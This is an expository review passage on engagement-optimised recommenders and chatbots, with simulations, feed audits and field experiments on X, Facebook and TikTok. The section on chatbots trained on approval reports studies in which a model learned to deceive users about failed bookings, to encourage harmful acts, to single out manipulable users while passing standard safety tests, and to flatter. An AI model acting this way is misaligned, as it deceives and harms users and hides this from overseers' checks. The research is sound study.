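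The researchers tested this with a game in which a learning program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next turn. A program that learns only from the current turn's points should always defect, and programs trained in the ordinary way did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many such programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With the outer loop, the programs often cooperated. Each one still learned only from its current points, but those that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores when the outer loop compared them, so their behaviour spread. It spread more when there were more programs and more frequent comparisons.

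Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news service in which seeing an article makes users more interested in similar ones, and users who like the top article come back more often. With an outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, so weak systems may show no sign of the problem. The researchers also tried moving programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

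The researchers stress that they built the influence on users into the simulation, so it can't show that real articles change people this much. It shows that a selection process can favour systems that change users even when each system is trained without regard to the future. Companies also test versions of their software against each other and keep the best. If a test lasts long enough for users to change, a version that changes them profitably could be selected without anyone having designed it to plan ahead. But a company comparing two or three versions selects much less strongly than the outer loop did, and the simulations don't show how large the effect would be in that case.

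### Measuring and penalising a preference shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared short-sighted and long-horizon recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each simulated user's preferences as a point on a circle, and all the users started in about the same place. Users chose more predictably at two other places on the circle, which let a recommender get more engagement from them there. The users gradually moved towards preferences that the content they expected to see would satisfy, a rule the researchers adapted from an economic theory.

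The researchers scored the items users chose in three ways: by users' preferences at that moment, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random items, which was a way to estimate the natural shift in preferences. In two further versions, they added the second and third scores to what the recommender maximised, which penalised it for moving users away from those preferences.

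| Recommender | Engagement (current preferences) | By starting preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by driving users into one small part of the circle, where they chose items that their earlier selves would have given a slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly.

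With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender left users much closer to where they started. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which would probably matter to a company that depends on advertising. The high sum is unsurprising, because this version was trained to maximise it.

Their test with a learned model of the users is more informative, because a real platform can't see anyone's preferences. They trained recommenders on a model that had learned only from past choices. Judged by the simulated users' true preferences, the penalised long-horizon recommender still scored far higher than the unpenalised one, 15.52 to 3.36. However, the learned model estimated the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A platform that relied on such a model might rank its options correctly and still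 badly underestimate the harm.

The penalty also has a drawback for users, because it discourages every departure from the chosen reference points, including a new interest that someone is glad to have found. The researchers chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change people. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind happened in practice.

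Clicks can also rise without the user changing, because the system has learned more about them. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a real short-video platform that boosted videos of celebrities urging viewers to sleep between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among users in the randomly chosen campaign group, and their overall use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. The researchers think the platform had been showing too few celebrity videos to people who already liked them, and that the campaign produced the data that corrected this, so the recommender kept supplying similar videos. In the ten-post example, Denise would always have been willing to click on half of the provocative posts, and only the system's estimate would have risen from 20%. The click records could look the same whether she had changed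 or the system had learned more about her.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbot companies can use user approval as an objective in much the same way. In reinforcement learning, a model produces replies, receives scores and becomes more likely to produce replies like those that scored well. If users provide the scores, the model learns to produce whatever earns their approval.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this with a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The model learned to encourage simulated users who wanted support for taking drugs or stealing, and to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. It also learned to play down the risks when users were unsure whether to try something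 harmful, because in this simulation those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards.

The researchers then made most of the simulated users in the therapy-style conversations reward honest advice. Even when only 2% were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged harmful behaviour only with them and gave everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) showed no difference between this model and the original.

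Safeguards helped only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Most of this behaviour didn't depend on planning ahead. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. In preliminary tests with up to ten steps, the researchers saw no significant increase in harm, though they say their training was too unstable to draw a firm conclusion. Encouraging someone who wants encouragement earns a good rating immediately. This is more like the potato chips than the ten-post example, because the rating measures what pleases a person now, not what they would later endorse. The advice setting is closer to the ten-post example, because the model earned better ratings there by changing what the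 user did.

Later work explains part of the mechanism. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically that whether training pushes a model towards agreement depends, to a first approximation, on whether replies that endorse the user's belief score higher on average than replies that don't. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score, just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement.

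Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, then tested when a model singles people out. They varied the share of simulated training users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from none to half. They tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether the poster was at fault. The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. That figure rose by about 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training.

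The model had no information about which users wanted validation, so it became more likely to clear everyone. Asking it for honesty gave no measurable protection. Among at-fault posters, the clearance rate rose by an average of 11 points for those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and 13 points for those who made no request. When the researchers told the model during training what each user wanted, it cleared at least 96% of the validation-seekers, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with the rest.

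Whether the harm spreads across all users or falls on a few therefore depends partly on what the model can infer about them. A chatbot with a memory, or with access to someone's viewing data, would have more clues than the one Zhang and colleagues trained with the goals hidden. They didn't test whether such clues would be enough.

Meta has trained chatbots on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a Meta AI chatbot's reply. The version that gave most weight to hearts received 28% more of them in a live test and became more bubbly in tone, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Models trained too strongly to get hearts learned to end with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. About one message in a thousand gets a heart, so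 a 28% rise is a small change in how people react overall. The experiment didn't measure whether the chatbot changed anyone's beliefs or choices.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct pursuit of engagement, in Meta's chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised engagement in week-long tests. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much those users engaged. The engineers decided against using predicted user reactions directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. One reason was that a model could learn to flatter, because they had found that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. Instead, they trained mainly on the judgements of paid reviewers, who ranked replies by how engaging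 they were, and used predicted user reactions to help select training examples. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, takes OpenAI's withdrawals of overly flattering updates, such as the one to GPT-4o in 2025, as a sign that the problem isn't rare.

### How far this applies to real platforms

Many deployed systems are optimised over a short horizon. X's published formula adds up the predicted reactions to one post, with no term for how that post might change the next day's reactions. Meta trained its characters one reply at a time. The long-horizon argument therefore doesn't describe how these systems learn, although Carroll and colleagues noted a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement, including work at YouTube and Meta. Choosing between versions of a model by their longer-term results can also lengthen the horizon. Nie and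 colleagues trained on single replies but judged each new version by a week of engagement, which resembles the outer loop in Krueger's experiments, though with far fewer versions to choose from.

Users can leave, which limits what a platform gains by changing them. Suppose each provocative post in the ten-post example has a 5% chance of making Denise quit for good. The provocative posts then yield 3.05 expected clicks, barely more than the calm ones. At 6% they yield 2.89, so even a long-horizon system gets more clicks from calm posts. But the risk of users leaving restrains a system only if their departure lowers its score. In Krueger and colleagues' news service, the measure of success was accuracy, so a recommender could gain by driving away the users who were hardest to predict.

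Platforms also try to measure satisfaction and retention (whether people come back). Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they had wanted to spend, or checking whether they report more satisfaction after longer visits. If satisfaction falls as visits get longer, the content is probably moreish. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so they work better as a check on the ranking than as its main objective.

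Retention has a different weakness, which is that a returning user may be gaining almost nothing, because in Kleinberg's model people return whenever they expect any benefit. Aiming for retention also rewards a system for effects that appear days or weeks later, which could strengthen the incentive to change people. Han and colleagues found that retention is hard to predict from individual replies, and used hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to return.

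The most serious objection is that the simulated users are susceptible because researchers made them so. Researchers can't check how realistic these users are by questioning them, as auditors can ask real users whether they value what a feed shows them. Williams and colleagues reply that their result only requires a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers. That is plausible, but it leaves open how common such users are and how reliably a deployed chatbot could recognise them. Akbulut and colleagues followed real people for five days, but didn't train their chatbots on those people's approval. A more direct test would train a chatbot on real people's approval while following those people over time. Williams and colleagues considered this too costly for their settings, and possibly unethical, since it would mean repeatedly releasing a chatbot that might be learning to encourage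 drug use or theft.

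## What audits find in engagement-ranked feeds

An audit compares the posts a ranking algorithm shows people with the posts another ordering would have shown them. Auditors can do this without the platform's code or trained model. If the accounts belong to real people, auditors can also ask them whether they wanted to see the posts.

### How an audit works

Some auditors use sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues made 323 successful runs with such accounts over 27 weeks of the campaign. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts were more likely to see attacks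 on Democrats (14.2%) than Republican accounts were to see attacks on Republicans (5.8%). The videos' likes, views and other visible engagement didn't explain the gap. The researchers couldn't tell whether it came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else.

Sock-puppet audits cannot show whether users want what a feed gives them, because the fake accounts have no wishes. Critics also object that a ranking algorithm reflects what it has learned from users, which makes its effect hard to isolate without real behaviour. Other auditors therefore study real accounts. In one of the largest such studies, described in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Twitter worked with academics and randomly gave about 2 million users a chronological feed. Twitter's ranking algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones.

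A chronological feed is a useful baseline because it reflects whom the user has chosen to follow. If Denise follows angry people, both of her feeds will contain anger, and comparing them shows how much anger the ranking adds. But extra anger in the ranked feed doesn't prove that the ranking went against her wishes. She may like those people's angry posts best and have no way to ask for more of them. To find out, the auditors have to ask her whether she wanted to see the posts.

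### Twitter's feed in February 2023

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited the feeds of 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so they couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

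Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, with the two feeds mixed together. They judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like this one. If they considered a tweet political, they also rated how partisan and hostile it was and how it made them feel about each political side. The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations:

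| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

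Readers felt slightly happier with the engagement feed, by 0.12 SD, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings keep users coming back. The results were similar when the researchers had GPT-4 label the tweets' content instead of relying on readers' judgements.

Overall, participants liked the tweets in the engagement feed very slightly better than those in the chronological feed, but they liked its political tweets less. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement feed, so the ranking was succeeding by the company's measure while showing people political tweets they said they didn't want.

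Participants reported their feelings about the opposing side straight after reading each tweet. Testing whether such reactions last requires a longer experiment, such as the seven-week one described in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). The algorithm also influences the chronological baseline, because people tend to follow accounts the ranking has shown them and may learn to write the kind of tweets it ranks highly. The comparison could therefore understate the algorithm's total effect.

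Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. They scored the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, giving 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement feed.

But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents, which left a larger share from the reader's own side. Hostility fell mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. In a variation, breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share from the reader's own side. The pool of tweets was small, though, and engagement ranking had chosen about half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets by opponents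 for people to choose.

### Values and replies on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked users about their values instead of about individual posts. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and measured how much each person cared about the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. They used a language model to identify the values that posts expressed, then examined which values made a post by a followed account more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

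Rank correlations run from 1, when two rankings match exactly, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between users' values and the values in posts by accounts they followed was 0.302. Between users' values and the values the algorithm amplified, it was −0.150. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values, but when the algorithm chose among those accounts' posts, it tended slightly to amplify values that mattered less to them. It favoured posts about tradition, obeying rules and keeping society safe, and demoted posts about caring for others.

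The correlation was −0.229 for Democrats and only −0.041 for Republicans. In a second study by the same team, it was −0.199 for Democrats and slightly positive, at 0.037, for Republicans. The evidence that X amplifies posts at odds with users' values is therefore much stronger for Democrats than for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues think the cause is that people reply to things they object to. If Denise replies to a post about lazy tenants to tell its author he is wrong, the system records the reply, predicts that she will reply to similar posts, and shows her more of them. Each time she argues again, that prediction gets stronger. Likes and reposts correlated with users' values in both parties (0.22 to 0.41), but for replies the correlation was close to zero (−0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans). Stanford's account of the research, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*,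 is too broad in reporting that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because likes and reposts showed the opposite pattern.

Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded, but X's formula weights them far more heavily than likes. The direct evidence about replies is limited, because the analysis used only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and about 65 of those were replies if the 6.8% share applies. The researchers say their explanation still needs a causal test. Epstein told 404 Media that X may simply have more right-wing content for Democrats to come across.

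Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded in August 2026 that X no longer favoured replies in this way, but he accepted much of the diagnosis. According to 404 Media, he called the reply predictor the largest source of "ragebait", posts that provoke people to get a reaction. He said that X had given predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost" the month before, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. In the August code, the mutual-follow bonus adds 15 to the weight on a reply, which makes it four times as large, not 15 times. Other replies still count for more than likes. Epstein's data are from 2024, so they can't show whether the change worked.

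### Feeds built from what people say they want

Several members of the same team have built an alternative, described in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025). A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's values. Users can give each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system adds up the weighted scores, as X does with its predictions. If Denise sets caring to 1 and power to −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for power gets 4 − 1 = 3 points.

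In the first experiment, 141 people compared two versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one weight recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who changed more than one recognised it 61.5% of the time.

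The order people created barely correlated with X's order (0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see. But the experiments tested whether people could recognise the new feed, not whether they preferred it. The comparison also included only posts that had already passed X's engagement filter.

How a platform asks users what they want seems to affect whether they prefer the resulting feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred the feed produced after an interview, 29% preferred the baseline feed and 23% had no preference. A structured form gave no clear gain, with 33% preferring the new feed and 28% the baseline.

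Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants gave more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but they did not engage more with the reliable sources.

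In interviews, each participant built a feed for an invented young person, such as an undecided 18-year-old voter. Most put reliable sources at the top. Their feeds resembled one ranked by total engagement less than random selections did, but contained a similar mix of political views. This differs from Milli's result, perhaps because choosing for someone else makes participants think about what people ought to read. Four participants built feeds much like the engagement-ranked one. Two did so deliberately, thinking as a company would, and the other two wanted trustworthy news but couldn't tell which sources to trust. The researchers had excluded people who showed no gap between their coins and their behaviour, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

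Language models can also re-rank a feed without asking the user anything. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave three models the YouTube viewing histories of 97 people. The models narrowed the range of political views near the top of the list when asked only to match each history. Two of them also promoted conspiratorial or extreme videos to people who had watched such videos before. Adding an instruction to broaden the selection and demote extreme content reduced the problem in all three. No one was shown the re-ranked lists, so their effect on viewers is unknown. The researchers also note that recent audits of YouTube itself found only very mild narrowing and no "rabbit holes" leading to extremism, so findings about X may not apply to every platform.

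### Does engagement show what people want?

Economists have good reasons to trust what people do over what they say. Survey answers may not predict behaviour, and participants may give the answer they think the researchers want. People can also say they would like more educational posts without having to give up an hour to watch them.

Experiments at Netflix support this view. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), better recommendations led people to watch for more hours, on more days, and to try more titles. The increase held steady or grew during the experiment. Viewing also shifted from the biggest hits to less famous titles that seemed to suit each viewer better. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) found that Netflix's current system produces considerably more engagement than older or non-personalised ones. People who return on more days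 and try more titles have probably found things they like. But both studies measure success by viewing, which in Kleinberg's model also rises when videos become harder to stop watching.

According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), a field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues estimated that consumers gained substantially from personalised rankings compared with a list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others.

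*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment comparing recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on what they actually wanted, and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was less well spent, and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. So even if choosing and enjoying a recommendation is evidence that people want it, it apparently isn't evidence that they are glad to have the service.

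Some actions also reveal more than others. A repost usually signals approval, while a reply may be an objection. Viewing is harder to interpret. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, an audit of TikTok, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained accounts to watch videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied the accounts' histories to test different ways of stopping the videos. Pressing "Not Interested" usually worked better than skipping, but users have to find the button in the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video. When the accounts began watching their topic again, many of their feeds filled up with it, though less often for betting. This serves users whose interest has returned but not those who have lapsed while trying to give up gambling, and the viewing data look the same in both cases.

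Stated values are also an imperfect guide to which posts users want. Someone who values caring may want to read about cruelty to oppose it, and may be glad afterwards to have argued with a stranger. When Jahanbakhsh's participants could adjust all 19 weights, their settings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with their personal values. A mismatch between a feed and a user's values, as in Epstein's study, is therefore weaker evidence of unwanted posts than users' answers to Milli's direct question about each tweet.

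Platforms can use both kinds of evidence. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers about individual posts in the ranking can make users more likely to return. If so, a company could give more weight to what people say they want without losing users, even if it loses some clicks.

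## What field experiments find when a feed is changed

People can scroll past the posts a ranking promotes without changing their minds. In field experiments, researchers test the effect on opinions by changing the everyday feeds of randomly chosen users, then comparing their survey answers with those of users whose feeds stayed the same.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. These users engaged less with the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political posts, but neither their political attitudes nor their polarisation measurably changed. Guess and colleagues published the results in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*

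*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists three other experiments on Meta's platforms that had similar results. One reduced the number of reshared posts, another showed people less from sources that shared their politics, and a third removed political adverts. None had a detectable effect on polarisation. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that the provisional conclusion had been that ranking algorithms had no measurable direct effect on politics.

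However, the people in these experiments were already using a ranked feed. If years of ranking had influenced them, a few weeks or months without it might not reverse the influence. To find out how starting to use a ranked feed affects people, researchers needed users who didn't have one yet.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 X let users choose between a chronological feed called "Following" and the ranked "For You" feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without X's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, between July and September 2023. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to their feed and returning for a second survey. About 85% of the 4,965 people who finished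 said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Before the experiment, 3,759 participants used the ranked feed and 1,206 used the chronological one. Random assignment moved about half of each group to the other feed, which switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others. Gauthier and colleagues compared those who switched with those who had started on the same feed and stayed there.

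The table shows the differences in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for switching on. None of the differences for switching off was statistically significant.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
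| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Did not view Volodymyr Zelensky positively | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

About 25% of people who switched the algorithm on called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The Republican-leaning priorities included inflation, immigration and crime.

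When researchers ask many questions, some answers will differ between groups by chance. Gauthier and colleagues therefore combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on this index (interval 0.04 to 0.21), which is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, because only about 600 people switched the algorithm on. For example, the true increase in hostility to the Trump investigations could be less than 1 point or more than 10.

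Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect. A small sample doesn't explain this, since that comparison includes three times as many people as the one for switching it on. The published figures imply an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 SD for the effect on the combined index, which excludes a leftward shift as large as the rightward shift among people who switched the algorithm on.

Neither switch measurably changed which party people supported or how warmly they felt towards each side. Someone who already leaned Republican might come to care more about immigration, or think worse of Zelensky, without liking Democrats any less. Most of the shift in opinion came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample is too small to test these group differences reliably.

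### Why switching off may not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm introduces people to accounts, which they then follow and keep following. The researchers collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts by news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and posts by political activists appeared 27% more often. Conservative posts were 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed, and liberal posts were 3% more likely.

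People who switched the algorithm on also became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 SD. As a result, by the end of the experiment, the share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched (interval 2.6 to 15.5). People who switched the algorithm off showed no significant change in the kinds of accounts they followed.

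Suppose Denise uses the chronological feed until July, then tries "For You" and follows an activist whose posts she finds there. In September she goes back to the chronological feed, where she still sees the activist's posts. A researcher who began studying her in September would see little change in her opinions and might conclude that the algorithm had never affected them.

The same reasoning could explain why giving up a platform sometimes changes people's politics. Gauthier and colleagues recount that people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. A similar experiment in 2020 found a drop in reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Deactivation removes posts from followed accounts as well as the ranking, so these experiments can't show how much the ranking contributed.

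This explanation fits the data, but the experiment didn't test it fully. No participant switched the algorithm on and later off again, so the idea that the effect persists comes from comparing different people. The data on followed accounts cover fewer than half of those who started on the chronological feed. The researchers also didn't show that following new accounts changed anyone's opinions. The increase in people following any conservative account was only half the size of the shift in views of Zelensky, so posts people saw in the ranked feed from accounts they didn't follow probably mattered too.

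The two starting groups also differed. People on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older, more likely to have a college degree and used X more often. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but the researchers couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured. For example, people who like to control what they see might react more strongly to being switched to an algorithmic feed.

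Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the shift in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking for attention. On this view, the algorithm promoted engaging political posts, which happened to be more conservative in that place and year. The experiment can't distinguish this from a deliberate preference for conservative posts, because either could have produced the same feed. The effect might run in a different direction in another country or on another platform.

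### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed differs from a ranked one in many ways at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only how often people saw one type of post. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed on X and sent it to the researchers' server, where a language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The system treated a post with at least four as polarising. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the researchers began changing the feeds.

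The researchers ran two experiments side by side in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 people in total. One moved polarising posts far down the feed. The other added more of them, taken from other participants' feeds and matched to the user's political side. Each experiment had its own control group and lasted ten days, but the first three days were a baseline, so the changes to the feed lasted only a week.

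The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen fewer polarising posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (interval 0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but the results support each other because the effects were in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, so few of them are likely to have adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

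The larger change to the feed didn't have a larger effect. Moving hostile posts down cut people's exposure to them by 91%, while adding hostile posts raised it by only 23%, yet feelings shifted by about the same amount. Adding hostile posts may have a stronger effect than moving them down for the same change in exposure, or the estimates may be too imprecise to show the difference.

Piccardi and colleagues also used small surveys inside the feed to measure emotions. On a 100-point scale, people reported about 5 points less anger when they saw fewer polarising posts and about 5 points more when they saw more. The final survey showed no significant difference in emotions over the previous week. The anger that Milli and colleagues found in their audit may therefore also fade quickly, while a slight coldness towards the other party can last until the next day. Piccardi and colleagues didn't survey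 people again, so it is unknown how much longer the coldness lasts.

The researchers compare their effects to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but a change over one week may fade just as quickly, and the full effect is only about 2 points out of 100.

### Five alternative rankings over several months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether effects of this kind also occur over a longer period and on other platforms. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to propose new ranking algorithms, chose three with the help of expert judges, and added two of their own. A browser extension applied these rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election. The sample was the 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. About 29% were in a control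 group that kept the platforms' own rankings.

The five rankings worked as follows:

- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same, but also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that cut across party stereotypes, such as one about a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
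- Diverse Approval replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political views, matched to topics the user already saw.

Across all five, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines ratings of both parties' supporters with questions about how comfortable people feel having friends from each side. On the 100-point rating scale alone, the gap between people's warmth towards their own side and the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. That change was significant only at the 10% level, so chance is a somewhat more plausible explanation for it than for the change in the index.

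In the next table, an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level. The user-experience index combines answers to questions about useful information, meaningful connections and upsetting or harmful content. A negative figure on the index means a worse experience.

| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | User experience (SD) | Minutes a day on X | Minutes a day on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 | −0.30 |
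| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* | −0.37* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* | −0.46* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* | +0.06 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 | −0.38* |
| **All five together** | **−0.027*** | **−0.038*** | **+0.32*** | **−0.37*** |

All five rankings reduced estimated polarisation, which makes the combined result more believable. The differences between them are too small to establish which works best. Stray and colleagues also found a small rise in general trust in others, but no significant effect on well-being, support for political violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news. Even the ranking that added news didn't measurably improve people's knowledge of it.

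The researchers named ten main outcomes in advance, and with that many, one or two might look significant by chance. A strict correction divides the usual 5% threshold by ten, to 0.5%. The worse user experience and the extra time on X would meet that threshold, but the drop in polarisation wouldn't. The evidence that these rankings made the platforms slightly less pleasant to use is therefore statistically stronger than the evidence that they made people less polarised.

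The effects on time were also mixed. Participants spent about 3 minutes a day on X in their desktop browsers, so an extra 0.32 minutes is an increase of roughly a tenth. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit, and their total time on the three platforms fell by about 11 seconds a day, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team writes in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why X differed from the other two. The team suggests the experience may have got worse because it hadn't tested the rankings on users first, or because news about the other side is "just kind of a downer".

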